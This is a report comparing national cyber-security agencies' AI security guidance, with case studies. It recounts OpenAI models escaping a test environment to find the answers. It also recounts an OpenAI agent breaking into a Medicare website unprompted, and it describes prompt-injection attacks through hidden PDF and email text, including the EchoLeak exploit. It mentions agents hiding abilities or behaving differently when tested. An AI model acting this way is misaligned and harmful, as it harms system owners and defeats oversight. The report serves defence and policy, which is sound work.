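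Assessors apply the AI controls to systems that use AI and hold information marked "OFFICIAL: Sensitive" or higher. Many of these systems belong to cloud companies that sell to the government. A cloud service must have been assessed in the previous 24 months, against the version of the manual in force at the time. An existing authorisation therefore stays valid, and some services may not face the new controls until 2028. But adding an AI feature to an approved system counts as a major change and brings the next assessment forward. Cybernion warns that organisations often overlook this when they add a chatbot or document summariser that they do not think of as AI.

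The June controls are only advisory for a shop or a private hospital that does no government work.

### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI's models had carried out with no human attacker. It explained that OpenAI had been testing the models' maximum hacking ability, and that they left their test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

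ASD wrote that it was "aware of" the testing, and there is no sign that it examined the models or the affected systems. It had little reason to, since neither company is Australian. It quickly explained the incident to an Australian audience and treated it as evidence of how capable agents had become.

Its advice, mainly for organisations that run their own agents, was to limit an agent's permissions, have a person approve important actions, keep records and be able to stop the agent. It also referred them to a guide to AI agents that ASD had issued with American and other partner agencies. The advice is sound, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because somebody else's agent attacked it.

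ASD also recommended "strong model alignment" so that agents would not exceed their instructions. An ordinary company has no practical way to check a model's alignment. Checking it is a job for an AI institute, and Australia's was already supporting CSIRO's research on it.

To put the incident in proportion, ASD noted that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally restrict risky cyber activity, so the test did not reflect normal use. That is much less reassuring for other internet users than for OpenAI's customers, because a developer's internal models can reach other people's systems too. When ASD published its response, the government did not yet know that one such model had reached an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

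### The Medicare breach

Charlton had told the Sydney forum in July that Australia should act while such behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab", but it had already occurred outside the lab. On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

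Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from one government health body, then breaks into the Medicare site and retrieves public and non-public data.
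- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI reports a "security vulnerability" to an email address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
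- **15 September:** They confirm that the flaw is real.
- **About 19 September:** The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI institute learn of the breach, nine days after OpenAI's email.

OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor. The damage could have been much worse. Nobody in the Australian government seems to have noticed the intrusion in the twelve weeks before OpenAI reported it.

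*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that ASD was still investigating on 24 September and that three other government systems may have been compromised. A few days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for accessing government websites without permission and for its handling of the response. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences. ASD has not published its findings.

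The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the government's response to the incident. Under its *Terms of Reference*, the department worked with ASD, the AI institute, the Coordinator and Services Australia. This gave the institute a formal role alongside ASD in a security incident within months of the institute's opening. Agencies whose conduct was under review also helped write it, which is a reason to be careful with its more favourable findings. The defence minister, who is responsible for ASD, told reporters the review showed that the agencies overseeing cyber security were among the best in the world.

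PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* is more convincing in its critical findings. It found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early enough. The reviewers wanted technical agencies to share information with the Coordinator sooner.

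Services Australia confirmed the flaw that OpenAI had reported by email and repaired it, much as a security team would whether the report came from a student or an AI developer. But the most important fact was that an agent on an ordinary research task had broken into a government server without being told to. An AI institute would have seen at once why that mattered, and the Australian institute was among the last to hear about it.

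The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. It plans an AI safety law for 2027 and a new regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The AI institute would carry out those checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could do the job.

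The institute's funding of A$7.5 million a year was set before it had that task. ASD employs many people who can work out what an intruder did on a government server, and the institute will need some of the same skills to judge whether a model is likely to do it again. A written agreement to lend staff and share incident reports would cost little, and the two could sign one before the law takes effect.

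## How does Singapore divide AI security and AI safety between agencies?

Singapore's government named its AI Safety Institute in May 2024, and CSA published its main guidance on AI security that October. In Australia, by contrast, ASD was advising people about frontier models before the AI institute could test one. CSA's continued work on AI security suggests that cyber agencies are useful even where an institute already exists. Of the ten publications that CSA's *Publications* page lists from September 2025 to October 2026, three are about securing AI agents.

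### Who does what

Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million from two public bodies. That money was for the whole centre, which also works on subjects such as privacy technology, so it is not the institute's budget. Singapore used a centre that already employed researchers, and so avoided the long argument about legal form and pay that Germany is still having.

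The institute does much of its testing jointly with institutes abroad. It helped lead the multilingual tests to which Canada contributed three languages. The testers put harmful requests to models in ten languages and found that the models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. They also found that a model used to grade the answers varied in reliability between languages, so people had to check its grades. In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests of data leaks and fraud, and the UK institute led the tests of cyber attacks.

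The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry, writes the general advice on using AI responsibly. On 22 January 2026 it released a governance framework for AI agents. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* describes the framework as building on IMDA's 2019 guidelines. IMDA wants organisations to limit what an agent may do and which data and tools it can reach, to decide where a person must approve its actions, and to test and monitor it for as long as they use it. It also wants users to know when they are dealing with an agent, and the people who supervise the agent to be trained.

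The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds digital services for the rest of the government. Its engineers test the AI applications that public bodies use and make filters for them, so they see what happens when officials release a chatbot to the public.

CSA deals with attacks on AI systems. CSA, IMDA and GovTech all come under the digital ministry. Its minister, Josephine Teo, announced both IMDA's framework and the draft of CSA's advice on AI agents. Sharing a ministry and minister should make it easier for the agencies to settle who covers what.

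IMDA and CSA both want a person to approve an agent's most important actions, but they worry about different failures. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. For example, someone who has approved 500 correct payments may not look closely at the next one. CSA's draft included a threat in which an attacker overwhelms the approver, for instance by causing more requests than anyone can read.

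Dividing the work this way means more reading for the companies that have to follow the advice. A firm that wants to use one AI agent might read IMDA's framework, two CSA documents from 2024 and CSA's later addendum, whose draft alone ran to at least 85 pages. IMDA is also preparing guidelines on testing agents. A large bank can pay someone to read all this, but a shop with an AI booking assistant probably won't.

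### The 2024 guidelines, from planning to disposal

CSA's 2024 guidance consists of the Guidelines on Securing AI Systems, which contain the principles, and a Companion Guide, which suggests practical measures for carrying them out (CSA, 2025). Both are for "system owners", the people responsible for an AI system in an organisation. CSA intended to update the Companion Guide over time, according to Werner (2024). The Guidelines themselves had not changed by September 2025.

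An owner starts by assessing the risks, decides which to deal with first, chooses measures, and then either accepts the remaining risk or does more to reduce it. The Guidelines follow a system through five stages. For a clinic that wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions, they would work roughly like this:

- **Planning and design:** The clinic trains its staff in the risks and assesses them before building anything. It might decide that the chatbot can give opening hours and explain procedures without seeing any patient records.
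- **Development:** It checks where the model, data and software come from, and considers security when it chooses between models. It keeps track of these assets and protects the computers on which developers work.
- **Deployment:** It secures the servers, plans what to do in an incident, and tests the chatbot before patients can use it.
- **Operation and maintenance:** It monitors what goes into the chatbot and what comes out. It treats an update as a change that could introduce new flaws, and it gives outsiders a way to report the flaws they find.
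- **End of life:** It disposes of the data and the model properly. Deleting the patient database is not enough if the clinic trained the model on it, because the model may have memorised some of the records.

The last stage is easy to forget, and CSA added it itself, since the British-led guidelines it co-signed in 2023 stop at operation and maintenance. Most of the other advice is ordinary good practice adapted to AI, much like the guide that ANSSI had published six months earlier. The Companion Guide draws on public catalogues of attacks, including MITRE ATLAS, a database of known techniques against AI systems. An owner can use the two documents as a checklist, but they do not show how often a measure stops an attack.

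### Finding the weak points in an agent's work

A checklist for a chatbot is less useful for an agent, because the danger depends on the order of the agent's actions and what it can reach at each step. CSA therefore wrote an addendum, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), to accompany the two earlier documents. CSA consulted on a draft from 22 October to 31 December 2025 and released the final version on 17 June 2026.

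According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the final text names two main risks. One is "rogue actions", in which an agent does something unintended or harmful. The other is disclosure of sensitive data, in which an attacker manipulates the agent into revealing it. Before choosing controls, the owner works out how much the agent can do on its own, maps its workflow to see where an attacker could interfere, and lists the risks of each of its capabilities.

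CSA illustrates the method with coding assistants, fraud detection and automated client onboarding. For onboarding, suppose a bank has an agent that reads a new client's application and identity documents, looks the client up in several databases, rates the risk, opens the account and sends a welcome email.

The bank first asks how independent the agent is. If it only prepares a file for an employee, a mistake mostly wastes the employee's time. If it opens accounts by itself, a criminal could have a working account before anyone at the bank has seen the application.

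The bank then draws the workflow and marks every place where outside material enters. CSA's draft included a technique for this, taint tracing, which programmers have long used on ordinary software. The bank labels anything from an untrusted source as tainted. Anything the tainted material influences is labeled tainted too, and the bank follows the labels through the diagram to an action that could do harm.

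The applicant's documents are tainted because the applicant controls them. A criminal could hide an instruction in a PDF for the agent to treat the identity check as passed. The agent uses the document to rate the risk, so the rating and the decision to open the account are also tainted.

| Step | What could go wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | Hidden text gives the agent orders | Pass on only a few fixed fields, such as name and date of birth |
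| Search the databases | The agent retrieves other clients' records | Allow a search only for the current applicant |
| Rate the risk | The agent ignores a match on a sanctions list | Have an ordinary program check the list |
| Open the account | The agent approves a criminal | Require an employee's approval for anything unusual |
| Send the email | The message contains confidential data | Use a fixed template and the address on the application |

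The control in the first row is the most effective because it stops most of the tainted text before the agent uses it for anything else. An attacker could still put an instruction in the name field, so the bank should also limit the field's length and reject odd characters.

Taint tracing is less precise for a language model than for ordinary software, where a developer can often follow a value line by line and show that it never affects another. A language model mixes everything it reads, so after one tainted document the bank has to treat all of the model's later output as tainted. Putting a control on every later step may make the agent too slow to be worth using. It is often better to split the job, as in BSI's two-model design, so that the part that reads strangers' documents cannot open accounts.

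Many companies rent their agents from a software supplier and cannot rebuild them, but they can still draw the workflow and use it to ask the supplier precise questions. A question like "Can your agent see other clients' files while it reads an application?" is much harder to answer with marketing material than "Is your product secure?"

According to Baker McKenzie, the addendum does not specifically address AI safety, fairness or transparency, and it leaves out the use of AI for cyber attacks and scams. But security and safety are hard to separate for agents. The bank's agent might open the wrong account because an attacker tricked it or because it misinterpreted the application, and CSA's definition of a rogue action seems to cover both. An employee's approval helps in either case, but finding out whether the model tends to exceed its instructions is the AI institute's job.

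### What the consultation changed

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, sent its comments the day before the consultation closed. AmChamSG's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation Feedback* (2025) praises the draft's practical cases and welcomes its non-mandatory status. A business group could be expected to favour voluntary advice, but the chamber also asked several good questions.

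The chamber asked how companies could detect tainted data without building expensive new systems. The answer depends on what CSA expects. Marking untrusted sources on a diagram might take a small team a day or two. Tracing them in a running system is a much larger job, because software has to label each piece of data and keep the label attached as the data moves between tools. The chamber also asked how important detecting tainted data was compared with the other controls, and how a company should decide what to trust, since that varies with its industry and size. For that decision, it suggested that CSA recommend classifying data by sensitivity or using an existing trust framework.

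It also asked what "adequate" human oversight meant, especially for irreversible decisions, and how people could supervise agents that act much faster than they do. This is probably the most important gap the chamber found. A bank can truthfully say that an employee approves every account, even if the employee has eight seconds for each. The bank could measure oversight by adding deliberately bad applications to the queue and counting how many the employee catches. CSA could recommend such a test without setting the same pass mark for every company.

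The chamber's other requests included:

- examples of regular penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system, especially after the software changes
- a reference to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation
- more practical help with personal data, preferably by using existing security certifications instead of new requirements for agents.

It is hard to tell how much of this CSA accepted, because its announcement of the final version does not list any changes. CSA described the addendum's contents in nearly the same words in October 2025 and June 2026, with the same two purposes and three examples, so it evidently kept the basic method. The measures also remained voluntary.

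According to Baker McKenzie's summary, the final text advises organisations to reassess their controls periodically and after significant changes to a system. This is close to what the chamber wanted from penetration testing, though the advice may already have been in CSA's draft. The summary lists human oversight among the controls but gives no standard for when it is adequate, and it does not mention ISO 42001, though a short legal summary could easily omit such details. Companies would find it easier to trust the next consultation if CSA published the main suggestions and its response to each.

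### How much of the technical work is CSA's own?

CSA says it developed the addendum with industry, government and international partners, but does not say who wrote which part. At least some of the threats came from other sources, since the chamber's letter refers to one by its number in a list from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. GovTech has its own method for assessing agents, which also starts from what an agent can do.

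The addendum still does more than repeat other countries' advice. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint guide to AI agents on 1 May 2026. CSA was not among them and had published its draft six months earlier. It took judgement to combine the known threats with a method that a bank or software company can follow, as it did to write BSI's audit criteria, but CSA did not need to attack an agent itself.

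CSA's clearest link with people who attack models is a discussion paper it wrote with FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety and tests models for weaknesses. They published it on 24 October 2025, two days after the consultation opened. CSA says the paper surveys ways to govern AI agents, who should be responsible for what, and important unsolved problems. Working with FAR.AI gave CSA access to expertise that few cyber agencies have, but a survey is weak evidence that CSA is skilled at testing models itself.

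CSA also funds research through a S$62 million cyber security programme office at Nanyang Technological University, which also hosts the AI institute. The programme covers much more than AI, so the sum is a poor guide to how much CSA spends on AI security. Sharing a campus should make it easy for researchers who study attacks to meet those who test models.

In October 2026 CSA published a security assessment handbook for AI coding assistants, for developers and security specialists. Coding assistants are a good subject because they read code and instructions from the internet, they can often run commands on a developer's computer, and a flaw they introduce may reach every customer who installs the finished program. A handbook for assessing them is closer to testing than general advice is, but CSA's short description does not mention any test results. If CSA ran the assessments on several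 popular assistants and published how each one failed, that would be much better evidence of technical depth than another guide.

CSA's public record looks more like ANSSI's 2024 guide than like the Canadian pilot with detection rules. CSA explains clearly how to secure a system, and it was early to do so for agents. There is little public evidence that it has run original experiments, although some of its work may be confidential.

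There also seem to be no public figures on how many organisations follow the guidance. The chamber expected the addendum to be an effective resource, but it was commenting on a draft and did not report that any member had used it. The praise for IMDA's framework is also weak evidence, because it came from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, which sell AI services, and from Resaro, which sells AI testing.

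Certification could provide better evidence. Under CSA's Cyber Trust scheme, an independent assessor checks an organisation's security, and CSA extended the scheme to cover AI in 2025. A company that wants the certificate has a commercial reason to follow advice that no law requires. CSA could publish how many certified organisations use AI agents and which controls they most often lack, and use those findings to decide what to fix in the addendum.

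## How much new technical content is in the agencies' joint guidance?

Joint documents make up much of what the five agencies have published on AI. None of the seven main ones appears to report an original experiment. BSI and its Italian counterpart led the work on the most inventive one, a list of facts that suppliers should disclose about their AI products. The least inventive is *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement in which the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries wrote that their recommended actions "are not new, but are now urgent".

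| First published | Document | Lead | Signatories among the five | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI system development | British and American cyber agencies | All five | Building AI systems |
| April 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | US National Security Agency | CSE, ASD | Running AI systems that somebody else built |
| 7 February 2025 | Building trust in AI | ANSSI | ANSSI, BSI, CSE, CSA | Risk analysis and checklist |
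| 11 August 2025 | Zero trust design principles | BSI and ANSSI | BSI, ANSSI | Designing systems around language models |
| 1 May 2026 | Careful adoption of agentic AI services | ASD, first of six named co-authors | ASD, CSE | AI agents |
| 12 May 2026 | Minimum elements of a component list for AI | BSI and Italy's ACN | BSI, ANSSI, CSE | What an AI system consists of |
| 22 June 2026 | Five Eyes statement | None named | ASD, CSE | Attacks that use AI |

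Some of the publication dates on ANSSI's website are wrong. ANSSI's page for *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* is dated 12 May 2026, but the agency's list of *Jointly led international publications* gives 11 August 2025. The May date can't be right, because BSI's Kühn presented the paper at a conference in Austria in November 2025. It would also make the French-German paper look like a response to the Five Eyes guide to agents, which came out almost nine months later. ANSSI's main AI page dates the agency's risk analysis to February 2024, a year too early.

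### Who signs and who writes

CSE signed six of the seven documents; ANSSI, BSI and ASD signed four each; and CSA signed two. These counts mostly reflect their countries' diplomatic ties, so they are a poor measure of how much each agency knows about AI security. Canada belongs to both the Five Eyes and the G7, France and Germany only to the G7, and Australia only to the Five Eyes. Singapore belongs to neither, so CSA signed only the two documents that went to a wider group of countries.

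An agency's signature on joint guidance does not necessarily mean that it helped write the text. The French version of ANSSI's risk analysis, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), credits the work to ANSSI and its French partners and lists the foreign agencies only as co-signatories of the English version. Nineteen foreign agencies from 18 countries signed, including BSI, CSE and CSA. Some may have sent comments, but their signatures show only that they were willing to endorse the text.

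Other documents credit their signatories with a larger role. The Five Eyes agencies "co-authored" the May 2026 guide to AI agents, though they do not say who wrote which part. ASD is listed first and the Australian government holds the copyright, so ASD probably had a leading role. The G7's cyber security group named BSI and ACN as co-leads for the component list. ANSSI, which also signed the list, publicly congratulated BSI and ACN on "negotiating and adopting" it, so it evidently regarded the work as mainly theirs.

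Even leading a joint document is partly diplomatic work. The G7 experts agreed on their list by consensus, in online and hybrid meetings between August 2025 and February 2026. BSI had to know the subject well to run that process, but it did not have to break into a model. Little can be inferred from a missing signature either. ASD did not sign ANSSI's analysis, but this does not mean that ASD disagreed with it or could not have judged it.

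### Zero trust for language models

In an older style of network security, a program inside a company's network could reach most other things on it. In a zero trust design, no user, program or model is trusted by default, and the system checks every access. BSI and ANSSI applied this idea to language models. Under this approach, a company has to treat its own AI assistant as a possible intruder, because a stranger's text may take control of it at any moment.

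The paper is for system architects, operators and public authorities. Kühn summarises its warning as follows: blind trust in a language model's output is dangerous, and running such a system without human supervision is inadvisable. A catalogue entry by a Colombian university, Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, names the six principles. In practice they mean roughly this:

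- Authentication and authorisation: the system establishes who or what is making a request, then checks whether that person or program may do it.
- Input and output restrictions: ordinary software limits what reaches the model and what the model's answers can set off.
- Sandboxing: the model runs in a closed environment, so that an attacker who takes over one session cannot reach other users or systems.
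- Monitoring, reporting and controlling: the operator records what the system does, looks for unusual activity and can stop it.
- Threat intelligence: the operator keeps up with new attacks and adjusts the defences.
- Awareness: staff learn what the system gets wrong and what an attack looks like.

Any network security team would recognise all six. BSI and ANSSI added an explanation of how they apply to a component that cannot reliably tell its instructions apart from the material it processes.

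### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose a sales manager has an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the company's shared drive and can send files. A stranger posing as a supplier writes to ask about delivery dates. The message contains a line of invisible text instructing the assistant to find the price calculation for a hospital contract and send it to an outside address.

BSI and ANSSI do not prescribe particular technologies. The measures in the table are one way to apply their principles to this attack.

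| Step | Principle | What the measure does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | Authentication | The mail server rejects forged senders | The attacker uses a genuine address of their own |
| The assistant reads it | Input restrictions | Software removes invisible text and labels the rest as coming from outside | The attacker writes the order as an ordinary visible sentence |
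| The assistant looks for the file | Authorisation | For a question about deliveries, it can open only the delivery folder | The delivery folder contains something confidential |
| The assistant tries to send the file | Output restrictions | Software holds any attachment to a new address until the manager approves it | The manager approves without looking |
| The assistant tries another way out | Sandboxing | The assistant has no internet connection apart from a few permitted services | The attacker misuses a permitted service |
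| The company investigates | Monitoring | The log shows which email came before the file search | The file has already gone |

The authorisation step probably limits the damage most, because it still works when the trick has worked completely on the model. But it is easy to get wrong. The assistant acts for the manager, who is allowed to open the price calculation, so a simple check of the manager's rights would let the request through. The stranger could then use the assistant to get a file they can't open themselves, which security specialists call a "confused deputy" problem. To prevent this, the company has to limit the assistant's permissions to the task at hand instead of giving it access to everything the manager can open.

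In *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, the security firm NCC Group similarly recommends changing the functions a model can use according to the data it receives. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, for example, it could lose the ability to send files until the manager makes a new request. As with BSI's two-model design, the drawback is that the assistant could no longer answer a supplier and attach the right documents by itself.

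Threat intelligence and awareness apply to more than one step. The operator can add a newly discovered trick to the input filter, which helps against the next attacker who uses it. Training helps most when the manager has to approve the attachment, provided the approval request shows the file name and recipient clearly enough for a busy person to notice a problem.

A similar attack has worked on a real product. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an outsider steal data by sending one email. The victim did not have to click on anything, because Copilot retrieved the email during normal use and followed the instructions hidden in it. The attack evaded Microsoft's prompt injection filter and its measures for removing links, and the data left through a Microsoft web domain that Copilot's security policy allowed.

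Microsoft therefore had restrictions on both input and output, and the attack got around them. The sales manager's company could have the same problem. If software holds back attachments but the assistant can still load a picture from the web, an attacker may get it to put the hospital price into the picture's web address. The company has to find every route by which information can leave, including any its engineers have forgotten. Even then, the assistant needs permission to read some files and write to some people, and an attacker can try to misuse those permissions. BSI did not promise a complete defence in its later guide to evasion attacks either.

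The paper does not seem to include figures on how much each principle helps, so a company that can adopt only two of the six cannot tell which two to choose. BSI and ANSSI could have measured this by running a few hundred such emails against an assistant, switching the protections on one at a time, and counting how often the file leaked.

### What changed as agents spread

ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) and the Five Eyes guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), came out almost fifteen months apart, but much of their advice is the same. Both describe prompt injection through outside material, and both recommend giving AI systems as few permissions as possible and having people approve important actions. ANSSI told organisations to limit the use of AI for automating critical actions on other systems. The Five Eyes guide is much stricter,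 recommending agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

This rule is easy to understand, but it already conflicts with practice. The agencies observe in the same guide that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

The largest addition concerns identity. ANSSI's checklist covers who has access to the AI system at each stage of its life. Under the 2026 guide, the agent also needs its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and credentials that expire when a job is finished, and the system should check the agent's permissions at every request. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a customer support agent gets its permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent and uses the old permissions to reach account functions, and then the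 neighbouring agents that handle bills and refunds.

Trust between agents is another new subject. The guide describes a purchasing agent that has broad access to email, contracts and payments, and whose decisions other agents come to rely on. An attacker who compromises one of its minor tools can then change contracts and approve payments. This sets off no alarm, because the records show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

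The agencies also added some useful advice about tools that is unlikely to occur to a manager. An agent often chooses a tool by reading its description, and tends to prefer more persuasive ones. Attackers can exploit this, or publish a malicious tool with a name similar to a genuine tool's. The agencies therefore want organisations to write tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, and to keep a list of approved tools and versions.

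Part of the guide covers harm that involves no attacker, which is more surprising from cyber agencies. For example, an agent told to maximize a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have hidden their abilities or given false information, and that agents may behave differently when tested. ANSSI's 2025 analysis mentions hallucinations and excessive reliance on automation, but not models that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended.

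The agencies reported no tests of their own on any of this. ANSSI had urged cyber agencies and AI institutes to work together and define who is responsible for what. The Five Eyes agencies' long reading list contains nothing from an AI institute, although such institutes study these behaviours.

The agencies borrowed one promising method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, from safety engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and identify the conditions that would make each action unsafe. For example, the sales assistant can safely send a file if the manager requested it, but not if the request came from an email. The method suits agents because a file can leak even when the mail server, the drive and the assistant all work as designed.

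The guide is a good collection of known problems, with a few specific points that were still unfamiliar to many companies. The agencies refer readers to public catalogues of attacks from OWASP and MITRE, and they admit that the limits of current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They sort their more than 100 recommendations by audience (developers, vendors and operators) but do not rank them. A small firm can cut an agent's permissions in an afternoon, but it will have much more trouble following the advice to use interpretability tools, which are meant to show why a model made a decision.

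### A list of ingredients for AI

The component list has more new content. A software bill of materials lists the parts of a program. The G7 group adapted it to AI, first in a short concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which BSI published that June. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed eleven months later with a detailed version, which arranges the entries in seven groups: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance.

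Suppose a hospital buys a program that sorts patients by urgency, and researchers later find a backdoor in a popular free model. The hospital needs to check whether its program contains that model, but searching for the name won't help if the supplier trained the model further and renamed it, as it may have done. The G7 list also has a field for the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. With that entry, the hospital can find the connection in minutes instead of waiting for every supplier to answer an inquiry.

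The list also includes a hash value, a short code calculated from the model's file. If anyone changes the file, the code changes too, so the hospital can check that it received the same file the supplier described. However, the hospital can't tell from the code whether the model was safe to begin with, because a model trained on poisoned data also has a valid hash.

In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis distinguishes the new elements from those taken from ordinary software lists, such as identifiers, hashes, licences and dependencies. The additions include a model's lineage, training and protection against prompt injection, and the origin and sensitivity of its data. The experts had to choose which facts about a model would help a defender and then persuade seven countries to accept the same definitions, which is technical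 work but closer to writing a standard than to research.

The list also depends on suppliers' honesty, since they will often fill it in themselves. When a producer gives no version number, the supplier may enter "unknown". The G7 group made the list voluntary and left the implementation details to others.

### Does anyone use it?

The joint guidance largely restates published research and ordinary security practice. The five actions in the June 2026 statement are to expose fewer systems, install updates faster, deal with outdated systems, control access and prepare for incidents. A competent adviser could have given the same list before ChatGPT was released. Two days after the June statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated most of the list in a statement of its own.

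Guidance can be useful without being new. A security officer who wants a supplier to give every agent its own identity will have an easier argument if she can cite six government agencies rather than a blog post. A supplier with customers in several countries would also prefer to answer the same questions everywhere. This only matters if the agencies' wording makes it into contracts, audits and standards.

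Some of the joint guidance has reached standards work. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the 2023 guidelines and the 2024 deployment advice among its references, along with CSA's own guidelines. The UK took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which has since published baseline security requirements for AI. The Five Eyes agencies then recommended both the code and the ETSI requirements in their guide to AI agents. Some of this is agencies citing one another, and a reference shows only that the drafters knew of a document. Still, voluntary advice could plausibly become a standard that buyers can write into contracts this way.

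The joint guidance comes closest to a binding rule in Australia. Two controls that ASD added to its *Information Security Manual* in June 2026, on human approval and on unusual behaviour, match recommendations in the joint guide to AI agents published a month earlier. ASD may have planned the controls before the guide came out, so it is unclear which influenced the other. Either way, assessors using the manual will check for measures that five other agencies also endorse.

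The component list quickly attracted outside interest. OpenRegTech, a group of developers, wrote a machine-readable version, *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), which other programmers can build into their tools. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) cited both G7 papers as evidence of government support for such lists. At the end of July, American agencies and partners including ASD, CSE, ANSSI and BSI issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), an updated list for software in general. The AI list supplements general software lists, so companies that already produce those have less work to do. There seems to be no public count of suppliers that give customers an AI list.

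Audits may come next, at least in Germany. In July, BSI published a draft framework for assessing AI systems and invited comments until the end of August, according to the security company usd's *A5* (2026). If BSI includes the component list and the zero trust principles in the final version, an auditor could use it to ask for the list or to check an assistant against the principles.

Law firms have also told their clients about the guidance, and A&O Shearman summarised the guide to AI agents on the day it appeared. This suggests that lawyers expect customers, insurers or courts to ask about it, but it is not evidence that any client changed a system. Outside Australian government work, a company can apparently ignore all seven documents without penalty unless a customer asks about them.

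## Which agencies could test the most capable models themselves?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a flaw-finding model, on 7 April 2026. It is a useful test case because Anthropic let so few organisations use it. Of the five agencies, only Canada's CSE has publicly described using the model, and none seems to have published an evaluation of it.

Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking for general release, so it first gave the model to about 50 organisations, mostly American companies, under Project Glasswing. Partners such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft ran Mythos on their own software to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

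Everyone else had to judge Mythos from what other people wrote about it. If a tax office wants to know whether an attacker with Mythos could get into its payment system, a tester who has the model can build a copy of the system, let Mythos attack it and see where it gets stuck. Without the model, the tester has to guess from a test on someone else's network, which may be much easier to attack. German banks had this problem in April. The Bundesbank's Theurer said they were aware of the threat but could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying" (The Star, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026).

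Mythos needed independent testing because Anthropic, which had described the model's abilities, gains customers if people believe it is uniquely powerful. Some critics called the limited release a marketing ploy, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.

### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and has measured models' hacking skills since 2023. It published its test of Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

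In the first, the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each exercise tests a particular skill. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind of test is closer to a real intrusion. The institute built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

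Long attacks are hard because a small chance of failure at each step compounds. If a model succeeded at each step 96 percent of the time and a single failure ended the attempt, it would complete all 32 steps about 27 percent of the time. Real models can go back and try something else, so more computing power helps. The institute let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos was still improving at that limit.

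The test networks had no defenders, so the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave it network access at the start. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. Because the model made only 10 attempts and succeeded in 3, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent.

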